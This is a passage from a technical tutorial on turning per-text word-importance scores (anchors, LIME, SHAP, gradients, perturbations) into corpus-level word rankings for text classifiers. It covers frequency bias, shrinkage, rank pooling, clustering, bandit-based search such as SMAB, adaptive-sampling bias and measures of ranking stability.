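Mor and colleagues' own formula treats some flags as mistakes. It assumes that unflagged occurrences come from a background distribution of words, $p$. A flagged occurrence comes from a distribution of important words, $q$, with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise is a mistake drawn from $p$. The aim is to estimate $q$.

Let $a(w)$ be the word's share of all flagged occurrences in the corpus and $b(w)$ its share of all unflagged ones. The model fits best when it reproduces both shares, so $p(w)=b(w)$ and $\alpha q(w)+(1-\alpha)p(w)=a(w)$. Solving for $q$ gives the score:

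$$G_{pr}(w)=\frac{a(w)-(1-\alpha)\,b(w)}{\alpha}$$

"Refund" has 30 of the 71 flagged occurrences and 20 of the 980 unflagged ones, so its score is $(0.423-0.5\times0.020)/0.5=0.82$. "The" has a larger share of the flags, 0.563, but it also has 98% of the unflagged occurrences, which reduces its score to 0.15. "Zircon" has only one flag, so its score is 0.03. Scores can be negative, which makes them invalid as probabilities. Mor and colleagues correct this by adding the same amount to every score and rescaling, which leaves the order unchanged.

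The result depends on $\alpha$, the assumed proportion of flags that are genuine. Mor and colleagues set it to 0.5. In the example, "the" ranks first again when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.85, and at $\alpha=1$ the order is the same as for the square root. The counts cannot be used to determine the right value, because the model can reproduce both sets of shares exactly for any $\alpha$ from about 0.43 to 1. A researcher who uses this score should try several values and see which words keep their places.

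The formula reduces the bias towards frequent words without removing it. If the method flags a word at the average rate for the corpus, then $a(w)=b(w)$, and the score equals the word's share of the corpus whatever $\alpha$ is. A word that makes up 6% of the corpus would then score 0.06, even if all its flags were mistakes. With $\alpha=0.5$, a rare word would need about 3% of all the flags in the corpus to match that score, which is a large share in a vocabulary of thousands. This may be why "it" still ranked sixth in the probabilistic list for genuine toy reviews.

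Even so, the probabilistic score's lists look more sensible than those from the other formulas. In tweets about the coronavirus that the classifier labelled positive, the same eight words led both the square-root and probabilistic rankings, but "corona" fell from 15th place under the square root to about 750th under the probabilistic score. The two rankings performed similarly in Mor and colleagues' deletion test, so the case for the probabilistic score rests largely on the reader's judgement of the words.

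### Shrinking the averages

A simpler correction is to pull each word's average towards the rate for the whole corpus, and to pull hardest where there is least evidence. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If $r$ is the overall rate of flagged occurrences and $k$ is the strength of the pull, the score is

$$G_{sh}(w)=\frac{A^+(w)+k\,r}{A^+(w)+A^-(w)+k}$$

This gives every word $k$ imaginary occurrences that behave like the average occurrence in the corpus. Here $r$ is 71/1,051, or 0.068. With $k=20$, the score of "zircon" drops from 1.00 to 0.11, because the 20 imaginary occurrences outweigh its single real one. "Refund" drops from 0.60 to 0.45, and "the", with 1,000 real occurrences, stays at 0.04. The top-ranked word is less sensitive to $k$ than the probabilistic score is to $\alpha$, since "refund" ranks first for any $k$ above about 0.8.

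The same formula works for numerical local scores if the sum of the word's scores replaces $A^+(w)$, the number of those scores replaces $A^+(w)+A^-(w)$, and the mean of all local scores in the corpus replaces $r$. A reasonable value for $k$ is the variance of local scores around their word's average, divided by the variance of the true averages across words. If these are 0.04 and 0.002, $k$ is 20. Shrinkage is therefore stronger when local scores are noisier and weaker when the true averages differ more between words.

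Researchers more often set a minimum count. Mor and colleagues tried the average after excluding words that occurred fewer than five times in the training set. This works well against chance flags. If 4% of flags on unimportant occurrences are mistakes and the mistakes are independent, an unimportant word with five occurrences has only about a 0.0006 chance of matching the 0.60 of "refund". But a minimum count excludes a word with four occurrences and treats a word with five the same as one with 5,000.

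A shrunken average estimates how strongly a word affects the model when it occurs. Someone auditing a spam filter may instead want to know how much the filter's behaviour across all messages depends on the word. Frequency should then count, so the researcher should start with a sum and subtract the amount that noise would produce. If noise accounts for a 4% flag rate, the adjusted sums are 0 for "the" (40 − 40), 28 for "refund" (30 − 2) and 0.96 for "zircon". The noise rate is hard to measure, and a small error in it matters most for common words. If the true rate were 3%, "the" would score 10 instead of 0.

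### Direction and spread

Unlike flags, changes in probability have a sign, so they can cancel when averaged, as they did for "dull". Noise makes it harder to choose between signed and absolute averages. Suppose editing one word raises the output by 0.30 in half of its texts and lowers it by 0.30 in the rest, editing another word has no effect, and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. Over many texts, both signed averages approach zero. The absolute averages are about 0.30 and 0.08, which separates the words but makes the second appear to have an effect.

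Squaring the changes makes the noise easier to subtract. The squared changes here average 0.10 and 0.01, and each average includes the noise variance of 0.01. Subtracting that variance leaves 0.09 and 0, whose square roots are 0.30 and 0. The researcher can estimate the variance by running each unedited text twice and averaging the squared differences between the two runs.

Any single average can also hide the difference between a word that matters a little in every text and one that matters greatly in a few. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined this problem for tabular data in *Summarize with Caution*. Software commonly ranks the variables in such data by their mean absolute score. In a model that predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, capital gains had a mean score of 0.73 and weekly working hours 0.43. Yet capital gains were among the three most important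 variables for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range (the gap between the highest and lowest scores) because of a few extreme cases.

When Okeson and colleagues showed seven developers several such rankings side by side, the developers became less sure of what the model had learned, as the researchers intended. Some used disagreements between the rankings to find suspicious data. The developers also worried about the time the approach would take.

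The maximum absolute score can identify words that matter greatly in at least one text, but it favours common words, because they have more chances of an extreme score. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.10, a word with no effect has an expected maximum of about 0.08 after one occurrence and 0.34 after 1,000. SHAP's *text plot*, part of the documentation for a package that estimates Shapley values, shows the maximum as an alternative to summing absolute scores over ten film reviews, after noting that one token ranked high in the sum partly because it was common. The range also favours common words. Okeson and colleagues' "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is much less affected, though it means little for a word with only a few occurrences.

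### Weighting occurrences and texts

A word that occurs several times in one text can count once for each occurrence or once for the text. Suppose "battery" occurs once in each of nine short reviews, with a local score of 0.40 every time, and 11 times in a long review, with scores of zero. Averaging over all 20 occurrences gives 0.18, the expected score for a randomly chosen occurrence. Averaging within each review first, and then across the ten reviews, gives 0.36, the expected average score in a randomly chosen review that contains the word. Weighting by text is usually safer, because occurrences in the same text share a topic and an author, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of occurrences in separate texts.

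Texts by the same author can cause a similar problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity that relied on the names of people who posted often. If one person wrote 50 of the posts, averaging by text would still count that person 50 times, while averaging by author would count them once.

The average also depends on which texts it leaves out. Van der Linden and colleagues describe theirs as an average over a word's occurrences, but their formula divides by the number of texts in which LIME gave the word a non-zero score. LIME can limit an explanation to a few words and score the rest as zero, so the formula ignores texts in which the word was not one of those few. If "the" scores 0.30 in each of 40 texts and zero in another 960, their formula gives 0.30, while the average over all 1,000 texts is 0.012. If scores could only be 0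 or 1, the formula would give 1 to every word that scored 1 in at least one text.

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, made a similar selection when studying a classifier that sorts web pages into eight types, such as how-to pages and discussion forums. They used a gradient method for the local scores, but the pooling works the same way for any method. To reduce noise, they kept only the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified page and averaged those scores. The word "to" made the top 15 for how-to pages. It may well be informative there, but the average includes only pages where it scored highly, so it cannot show how often the word was irrelevant.

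Local scores also tend to be smaller in longer texts, where each word is a smaller part of the evidence. Mor and colleagues limited their texts to 200 characters partly for this reason. A word that people use mainly in long reviews can therefore rank below an equally influential word from short ones. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, address this by weighting each score by its share of the total for its text. If $E(w)$ is the set of texts in which $w$ has a non-zero LIME coefficient $\beta_w(d)$, their score is

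$$S(w)=\frac{1}{|E(w)|}\sum_{d\in E(w)}\frac{|\beta_w(d)|}{\sum_u|\beta_u(d)|}\,|\beta_w(d)|$$

where $u$ runs over the words of text $d$. A coefficient of 0.60 contributes 0.45 if the absolute coefficients in its text add up to 0.80, and 0.12 if they add up to 3.00. Multiplying the share by the original coefficient prevents a text in which nothing matters from having much influence. If the only coefficients are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the first word has half of the total but contributes just 0.01.

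NormLIME still divides only by the number of texts in which a word has a non-zero coefficient, so it doesn't keep rare words from ranking too high. In a survey with 83 usable responses, people chose the picture that best showed what distinguishes a handwritten digit, and NormLIME got 939 of 1,660 votes, compared with 438 for LIME's pooling. This evidence doesn't address rare words, because every image had the same 784 pixel positions, whereas most words are missing from most texts.

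Ahern and colleagues also wrote LIME's pooling as the square root of the sum of squared scores, while the original takes the square root of the sum of absolute scores. The two formulas can rank words differently. The original ranks a word with ten scores of 0.10 above a word with a single score of 0.80 (1.00 against 0.89), while the squared version ranks it below (0.32 against 0.80).

### Pooling ranks instead of scores

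Another way to deal with scores on different scales is to keep only their order. The researcher ranks the words within each text, then combines the rankings like votes. This limits the effect of extreme scores, such as the 104 that Li and colleagues reported for "masterpiece".

The Borda count gives the last of $m$ candidates no points, the next one 1 point, and so on up to $m-1$ for the first, then adds up the points from all the voters. Kemeny's method looks for the overall order that contradicts the voters on the fewest pairs:

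$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{d}\#\{(u,v): d\text{ ranks }u\text{ above }v,\ \pi\text{ ranks }v\text{ above }u\}$$

Trying every order is feasible only for very short lists, since even ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders. For a whole vocabulary, a researcher would have to use an approximation.

Both methods work best when every voter ranks the same candidates, but each text's ranking includes only the words in that text. Suppose every text has 50 different words, "the" ranks in the middle of 1,000 texts, "refund" ranks first in all 50 of its texts, and "zircon" ranks first in its only text. The Borda totals are 24,500, 2,450 and 49, so "the" wins. Dividing by the number of texts gives 24.5, 49 and 49, so "zircon" ties with "refund". Using ranks instead of scores therefore still requires a choice between rewarding frequency and trusting single occurrences.

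Differences in text length also distort the ranking. The top-ranked word in a text of five words gets 4 points, while the 50th-ranked word in a text of 100 gets 50. Rescaling the points to run from 0 to 1 gives the top-ranked word in each text the same score, although one ranked above four words and the other above 99. Counting how often a word ranks in the top three, as Okeson and colleagues did, has a similar flaw, because three of the four words in a four-word text will be in the top three. Every text also has a top-ranked word, even if none of its words affected the output and the order is entirely noise.

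Kemeny's method doesn't assign points, but it needs pairs of words that occur in the same text. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) notes that the keywords of one document may not overlap with those of others in its class, which makes them hard to combine. If "refund" ranks above "the" in one text and "the" ranks above "zircon" in another, Kemeny's method puts "refund" above "zircon" even though no text contains both. One noisy result for "the" could change that order. Rank pooling is therefore better suited to a fixed prompt, where every test item yields a ranking of the same words.

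### What counts as one word

The ranking also depends on whether "answer", "answers" and "answered" count as one word or three. Rönnqvist and colleagues kept them separate, and the three forms ranked fourth, fifth and sixth among the words for discussion pages, with scores of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.45. Merging them would free two places in the ranking and combine their evidence, which is especially useful for rare forms. But merging can hide differences in how forms are used. In Mor and colleagues' data, "thought" was among the top words for genuine toy reviews, typically because a disappointed buyer had thought the toy would be better. Merging it with "think" could hide that pattern. Merging loses little when the separate forms have similar scores, as with "answer".

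When a model splits words into fragments, the fragment scores also have to be combined into one score per word. Rönnqvist and colleagues gave each word the highest score among its fragments, whereas adding the scores would tend to favour words with many fragments. A perturbation study can avoid this step by editing the whole word at once. Some software treats longer stretches of text as single units to reduce the number of model runs. In one review in SHAP's documentation, a stretch of 82 tokens has a joint score of 1.306. When SHAP pools scores over a corpus, it divides a joint score equally among the tokens, so each of these gets 0.016 whether or not it contributed.

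Many researchers remove stop words, the common words such as "the" and "of" that they expect to carry little meaning. This hides the most visible symptom of frequency bias, but it can also remove real findings. "Not" and "but" ranked highest by the probabilistic score for genuine toy reviews, and both are plausible signs of a complaint. It is better to correct for noise first and then decide which words to display. With the probabilistic score, removing words before counting also changes the scores of the remaining words. For example, removing "the" raises the share of unflagged occurrences that belong to "refund" from 2% to 100%.

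Words with several senses have the opposite problem. If "fine" has an average effect of 0.40 as praise and 0 as a parking penalty, and the two senses are equally common, its score is 0.20, which describes neither. A researcher can label the senses and score them separately, which leaves fewer occurrences for each. But a model may respond differently to the same sense in different contexts, and a dictionary will not list those differences.

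### Clusters instead of one list

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, group texts by the words that scored highest in them. They represent each text as a vector with one entry for every item in the model's vocabulary. They keep the text's five highest local scores, set all other entries to zero, and scale the vector to a standard length. They then use k-means clustering to group texts with similar vectors. They computed the local scores from gradients, but perturbation scores would also work.

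They applied this to 2,500 film reviews that a classifier had labelled negative. The largest of five clusters contained 71% of the reviews, and its top words were unsurprising, such as "terrible", "horrible" and "boring". Another cluster contained only 5% of the reviews, and its top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These came from ratings such as "4/10", which indicate the sentiment without any need to understand the review. About 98% of the reviews in this cluster contained a rating, and they made up half of the 245 reviews with ratings in the sample. Clustering on ordinary representations of the texts, without importance scores, did not isolate the reviews with ratings. A single ranking would combine the use of "3" in ratings with uses such as "3 hours long", and the slash would look like stray punctuation.

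Clustering can also separate the contexts in which a word appears. Ebert and colleagues examined 487 comments containing "gay" from a set that annotators had labelled as toxic or not. The classifier often treats the word as a sign of toxicity, and gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. But in some clusters of non-toxic comments, "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" were also among the five most important words. A single average for "gay" would have hidden these differences.

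The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, although Ebert and colleagues found similar results on the film reviews with other numbers. Texts whose words barely mattered also have as much influence as texts whose words had large effects, because every text's score vector is scaled to the same length. A researcher who wants rankings can pool the scores within each cluster, but each word's count will be smaller. The cluster of ratings contained only about 125 reviews, so its averages would need more protection from rare words than the full sample's.

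## Getting a ranking with fewer model calls

The cost of a ranking depends mainly on how many times the researcher has to run the model. For a fixed prompt, the number of calls is

$$C=W\times E\times T\times S+T\times S$$

where $W$ is the number of words in the prompt, $E$ the number of edits per word, $T$ the number of texts and $S$ the number of answers sampled for each input. The second term covers the unedited runs. With ZIP's average of 9.04 edits per word, a ten-word prompt tested on 150 items takes $10\times9.04\times150=13{,}560$ edited calls and 150 unedited ones, with one answer each. The reruns in ZIP's noise test roughly double that total. Using the same reruns for all ten words would add only about 1,400 calls, but an unusual set of reruns would then distort the test for every word.

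In a corpus, most words are missing from most texts, so $W\times T$ is far too high. The researcher should instead count the pairs $P$ of a word and a text that contains it, which gives

$$C=S\,(E\times P+T)$$

In *SMAB*, Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025) used 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, which contain 4,088 different words after preprocessing. Only 8,041 of the 3.6 million possible word–sentence pairs actually occur. With ten edits per pair, a full pass takes 80,410 model calls on edited sentences and 872 on the originals.

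The simplest way to reduce model calls is to limit the number of occurrences tested for each word. If the local scores of "the" have a standard deviation of 0.20, a random sample of 100 of its tens of thousands of occurrences gives an average with a standard error of 0.02, which is precise enough for most rankings. A researcher who wants a sum can multiply the average by the word's full count. This limit doesn't reduce the calls needed for rare words, which make up most of the vocabulary, so the methods below are designed to use fewer calls on words that are unlikely to rank highly.

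### SMAB: choosing words with a bandit algorithm

A multi-armed bandit problem is named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to those that have paid well. SMAB treats words as the machines and label flips as the payouts. It works as follows:

1. The software removes stop words and web addresses and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Each word is an "outer arm", and the sentences that contain it are its "inner arms".
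2. Each word receives a random starting score.
3. The algorithm picks a word, using one of the two rules described below.
4. A masked language model proposes ten replacements for the word in every sentence that contains it. The software discards any replacement that matches the original word.
5. The classifier labels the edited sentences. Each sentence gets a reward that depends on how often its label flips.
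6. The software takes the reward of a randomly chosen sentence, $r_1$, and the highest reward of any sentence, $r_2$. It combines them into a local score, $L_w=0.9\,r_1+0.1\,r_2$.
7. The word's corpus-level score, $G_w$, is a running mean of its local scores. If $N_w$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked the word, the new value is $(N_wG_w+L_w)/(N_w+1)$.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 7 until it has taken 200,000 steps.

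Thompson sampling is one rule for picking a word. It keeps a probability distribution for each word's score, draws a random number from each distribution and picks the word with the highest draw. A word with few trials normally has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes picked even if its current score is low. The other rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each word's score, with larger bonuses for words with fewer trials, and picks the word with the highest total.

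Thompson sampling for yes-or-no outcomes usually uses a distribution with two parameters that count successes and failures, so the distribution narrows as trials accumulate. In the formula printed by Pandey and colleagues, the two parameters always add to 1. A word with a score of 0.5 would then have the same wide distribution after 1,000 trials as after one, and the algorithm would waste steps on words it had already tested thoroughly.

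### A rule that favours common words

The paper adds that the software sets $L_w$ to 1 whenever it is above 0. Because $L_w$ includes the highest reward of any sentence, one edit that flips a label in one sentence is enough to raise $r_2$ above 0 and set $L_w$ to 1. The score then measures how often at least one edit flips a label, rather than how often a typical edit does.

Common words appear in more sentences, so they have more chances to flip the label. If each edit independently flips the label with probability $p$, the probability of at least one flip in $m$ edits is $1-(1-p)^m$.

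| Word | Flip chance per edit | Sentences | Edits per step | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and unimportant | 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Common and unimportant | 1% | 30 | 300 | 0.95 |
| Rare and important | 30% | 1 | 10 | 0.97 |

The last two words have almost the same score, although editing the third is 30 times as likely to flip the label. Removing stop words doesn't help with common content words such as "film".

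The rule appears in the text of the paper but not in its printed algorithm, so anyone who uses SMAB should check how the released code applies it. One published result fits this reading. On a set of template sentences, the UCB version gave every word a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. We would expect such scores if the masked language model proposed much the same replacements on every visit, because each word's local score would then always be 0 or always be 1.

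At every step, the classifier labels all the edited sentences, but the formula uses the rewards of only two. Averaging the flips over all of them would improve the score by removing the advantage of common words, and it would require no extra model calls.

SMAB also probably saves no calls in these experiments. Each step edits at least one sentence about ten times, so 200,000 steps take roughly two million calls or more on edited sentences, unless the software reuses earlier results. A full pass over SST-2 takes 80,410 calls, and one over the largest dataset that Pandey and colleagues list, a Greek set with 90,149 word–sentence pairs, would take about 900,000. They describe SMAB as efficient compared with block sensitivity, which requires exponential computation, but a full pass of single-word edits avoids that too. A bandit algorithm is more likely to save calls if each step makes one edit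 to one occurrence of a word and the corpus is too large for a full pass.

### Searching only for the top words

Someone auditing a classifier may need only the 20 most important words, and a method that looks just for these can ignore most of the vocabulary. Mor and colleagues designed a method like this for anchors, which are slow to compute because each one requires many edited copies of a text. The released anchor software took almost two days on 10,000 documents, and it still took more than an hour after they made the code more efficient.

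The search goes through the documents one at a time, starting with those that the classifier labels most confidently. (Other orders gave similar results.) After each document, it updates the words' scores and the list of the top 20. The user can stop at any time and still have a provisional ranking.

The search also drops words that have little chance of reaching the list. For each word, it computes the score the word would have if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, and it stops testing the word if that score is below the current score of the word in 20th place. For example, suppose words are ranked by their number of anchors, and the 20th word has 12 so far. A word with two anchors and seven occurrences left can reach nine at most, so the search drops it. A word with five anchors and 20 occurrences left could reach 25, so it stays. This filter cut the running time by 30% to 40%.

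The filter is safe with counts because the score in 20th place can only rise as the search continues. Averages can fall, so the filter can drop a word by mistake. Suppose the 20th word has an average of 0.60, and the search drops another word because it can reach only 0.55. The 20th word's average may later fall to 0.40, in which case the dropped word might have belonged in the top 20. The probabilistic score that Mor and colleagues prefer can fall in the same way.

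Other savings come from making each anchor test cheaper:

| Change | Why it saves time | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Draw replacements from the 50 most probable words instead of 500 | The masked language model has fewer options to handle | Consistently better |
| Accept less statistical confidence for each anchor | Each test needs fewer edited copies | Better, with one exception |
| Lower the precision threshold for words that have often been anchors | Such words need fewer edited copies to qualify | The largest loss of quality |
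| Skip stop words and words with fewer than five occurrences | There are fewer words to test | Negligible loss |

Accepting less confidence about each occurrence makes sense when the goal is a corpus ranking, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel when the researcher pools hundreds of occurrences. A mistake about one occurrence matters a great deal when the goal is to explain a single text.

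Lowering the threshold is riskier because it can reinforce early luck. A word that qualifies as an anchor a few times by chance then finds it easier to qualify again. The new threshold is

$$\tilde\tau(w)=\tau-0.4\,\frac{G_{pr}(w)}{N_w}$$

where $G_{pr}(w)$ is the word's current probabilistic score and $N_w$ is now its number of occurrences in the dataset. As printed, this formula would barely change anything. "Refund", with a score of 0.82 and 50 occurrences in the earlier example, would see its threshold fall from 0.95 to 0.943. Since this shortcut reduced quality more than any other, the software may lower the threshold by more than the formula implies.

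Together, the changes made the search up to 30 times faster, with what Mor and colleagues call a very mild loss of quality. The fast version generally found about 16 of the 20 words on the full version's list. The overlap was lower in some tasks when the classifier was BERT or a logistic regression. Some of the difference is probably noise, since two full runs with different random draws would not produce identical lists either. Deleting the words on the fast list also tended to lower the classifier's confidence less than deleting those on the full list, although it lowered confidence more for negative tweets about the coronavirus. The fast version seems a good choice for a quick look at what a classifier has learned, but it is less suitable for a study that depends on whether a particular word is in the top 20.

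### Gradients as a first screen

A researcher with access to the model's internals can find candidates with much less computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, the output's rate of change, at every position in the text. The researcher can then use the gradient to estimate the effect of any replacement without running the model again.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, set out the mathematics for whole prompts. Let $h_0$ be the model's internal vector for the original prompt, $h_1$ the vector for a reworded prompt, and $g$ the gradient of the log-probability of the next token $y$ at $h_0$. The first-order approximation is

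$$\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\approx g\cdot(h_1-h_0)$$

and the size of the estimated change cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths:

$$\left|g\cdot(h_1-h_0)\right|\le\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

The researcher can screen words by applying the first formula to the vectors of the original word and its replacement. The limit in the second formula is less useful for screening because it ignores direction. If $g$ has length 2 and the change has length 3, the limit is 6 even when the two are at right angles and the estimate is zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, so the limit can be many times larger than the estimate.

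Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit were more likely to switch between right and wrong answers when the template changed. This result supports using the limit to compare related models. Liu and Chu did not use it to rank words, and they acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors in such complex functions.

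The errors can be large when a model's output probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for "negative" and converts the total $x$ into a probability with the curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$. With a total of 4, the probability is 0.98. If replacing "dull" lowers the total by 6, the probability falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.86. But the curve is almost flat at 4, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.11. Measuring the total (the log odds) instead of the probability would avoid the error here, but not in a network that is nonlinear throughout.

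The approximation is also more reliable for small edits. Liu and Chu found that typing errors usually moved the internal vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Gradients should therefore work better for synonyms than for typing errors. Deletion is even harder to handle because it leaves no new vector to compare with the old one and shifts the position of every later word.

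Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual input. For "dull", averaging along the whole path from the replacement to the original gives the correct drop of 0.86. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared this method with real removals in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, though they removed changes to a model's internal vectors rather than words. They trained a small network to adjust these vectors at every token so that the model would respond to one prompt as if it had received another. The two prompts described the same ethical dilemma, but only one suggested that its author was in the wrong.

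For each text, Im and colleagues took the five adjustments with the largest integrated-gradient scores and five others at random. They removed each in turn and measured the effect. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between scores and effects, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Size of the adjustment alone |
|---|---|---|
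| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

These correlations are medians over texts. They probably overstate how well the method ranks adjustments, because it is easier to tell the highest-scoring adjustments from random ones than to order adjustments with similar scores. With correlations of this size, gradients would still be useful for choosing which words to test, but too inaccurate to replace the tests.

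A researcher might use gradients to pick 500 words out of 5,000 and then perturb only those. An important word with a small gradient would then never be tested. To check for such words, the researcher can also perturb a random 100 of the 4,500 rejected words. If five of them are as important as the selected words, the gradient screen has probably missed about 225 in all and needs to be less strict.

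### Why adaptive sampling biases the scores

A less obvious drawback of using early results to decide which words to test next is that it can bias the final averages. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that if a method favours options with high averages so far, the final averages are too low on average. With three or more options, the proof also requires that when the method doesn't pick an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. The theorem covers UCB-type methods, and the paper extends it to Thompson sampling.

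The bias arises because a word that does badly by chance in its first few trials gets few further trials, so its average stays too low, while a word that does well by chance gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true value.

One of their examples is small enough to work through. Suppose that editing either of two words flips the label half the time. The researcher edits each word once, then makes a third edit to whichever has the higher average, choosing the first word if they tie. There are three cases for the first word:

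- Its first edit flips the label (probability 0.50). It gets the third edit, and its expected average is 0.75.
- Neither word's first edit flips the label (probability 0.25). It gets the third edit because of the tie, and its expected average is 0.25.
- Only the second word's edit flips the label (probability 0.25). The second word gets the third edit, and the first word's average stays at 0.

The expected score is $0.50\times0.75+0.25\times0.25+0.25\times0=0.44$, although the true value is 0.50.

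Scores are too low by different amounts for different words, which can change the ranking. For two words with true flip rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Nie and colleagues find biases of $-\frac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$ for the first word and $-\frac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$ for the second. If the true rates are 0.82 and 0.80, the expected scores are 0.76 and 0.79, which puts the words in the wrong order.

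The bias also appears in longer experiments. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) simulates three options with true means of 1, 2 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions of 200 steps each, both UCB and Thompson sampling underestimated all three means on average. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a UCB method's estimate for the best option soon became almost unbiased because that option received most of the trials, but the estimates for the others could remain too low. A list of the top few words may therefore be fairly accurate even if the scores for lower-ranked words are too low.

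Ordinary Thompson sampling can also produce invalid confidence intervals, especially when several options tie for the best, according to *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026). Ties are likely in a word ranking, and even more likely under SMAB's rule, which can push many words' scores close to 1.

Choosing the top words creates a bias in the opposite direction, though the two biases won't necessarily cancel. If 5,000 words have noisy scores, some of the top 20 will be there partly by luck, so the top scores will tend to be too high.

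Scoring the chosen words again on fresh data deals with both problems. Nie and colleagues consider both this approach and a statistical correction. For example, a researcher could make 20 edits for each of 5,000 words, keep the best 200 words, and then make 200 new edits for each, preferably in texts that the first stage did not use. This takes 140,000 model calls on edited text, compared with a million for making 200 edits to every word. The published scores should come only from the second stage, where every word gets the same number of edits.

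## How stable the ranking is, and how to make it more so

Suppose a researcher publishes the 20 words that most affect a spam filter, and a colleague who repeats the work finds only 12 of them. The disagreement could have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

| Source of change | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random edits | Draw new replacements for the same words in the same texts |
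| Random outputs | Sample new answers to the same prompts |
| Choice of texts | Draw a new sample of texts from the same population |
| Small rewordings | Change the spelling, wording or layout of the texts |
| Retraining | Train the model again with a new random seed |
| A different model | Run the same edited texts through another model |

The researcher should change one of these at a time and keep the rest fixed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this for two sources, using tabular data such as loan applications. They retrained the model while keeping SHAP's settings fixed, then kept the model and redrew the 100 background rows from which SHAP fills in missing values. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and redrawing the rows caused more on large ones. In one example, two runs on the same model and rejected applicant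 gave two lists of the three main reasons, with no reason appearing on both.

Some methods have no randomness of their own. For example, deleting a word and reading a class probability gives the same score every time, apart from rounding. But a perfect match between two such runs shows only that the first two sources of variation in the table are absent.

### Measures of agreement

Spearman's correlation compares the positions of each word in two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and there are $n$ words without ties,

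$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation compares pairs of words. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ are both 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one run and 2, 1, 4, 3 in the next. Every word has moved one place, so $\rho=1-24/60=0.60$. Two of the six pairs have switched order, so $\tau=(4-2)/6=0.33$. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret, because $(1-\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that switched.

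These correlations suit a short list, such as the words of one prompt, where every position matters. They can mislead badly for a whole vocabulary. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 words, of which 100 matter and keep the same ranks in both runs, while the other 4,900 have no effect and fall in random order. Spearman's correlation is then only 0.06. If instead the words ranked 1 to 20 swap places with those ranked 21 to 40 and nothing else moves, the correlation is above 0.99999, although the two top-20 lists have no word in common.

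Top-$k$ overlap is better for a long list. It counts the words that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings. Some researchers divide this count by $k$, and others use the Jaccard index, which divides it by the number of different words in the two lists together. If two top-20 lists share 16 words, the two versions give 0.80 and 0.67, so a report should name the version it uses. The overlap expected by chance depends on $k$ and the number of words ranked. Two random top-20 lists from 5,000 words share 0.08 words on average, while two random top-5 lists from a 25-word prompt share one.

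With $k=20$, a word that slips from 20th to 21st place counts the same as one that falls to 4,000th, so it helps to report several values of $k$. Hwang and colleagues also use rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap at every depth, multiplying the weight by $p$ at each step. They set $p=1-1/n$, which works for their tables of 8 to 16 features. With 5,000 words, this would put the average depth at 5,000 and lose the emphasis on the top-ranked words. Setting $p$ to 0.95 puts the average depth at 20.

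A flip rate is the share of repeat runs in which a single claim about the ranking fails. The claim that "refund" outranks "free" fails when a run gives the opposite order. The claim that "refund" is the most important word in a text fails when another word ranks first.

Measures of the distance between scores are a poor substitute for any of these, because tiny changes can reorder scores that are close together. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a method whose scores differed between runs by a mean squared error that rounded to 0.00, but whose rankings had a correlation of 0.04.

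### Random edits and random outputs

Yang and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values. It masks random sets of words, runs the model on each masked text and fits a linear formula to the outputs, much as LIME does. They used it with five random seeds to explain a BERT classifier's label for each of 500 Yelp reviews, then compared the word rankings within each review.

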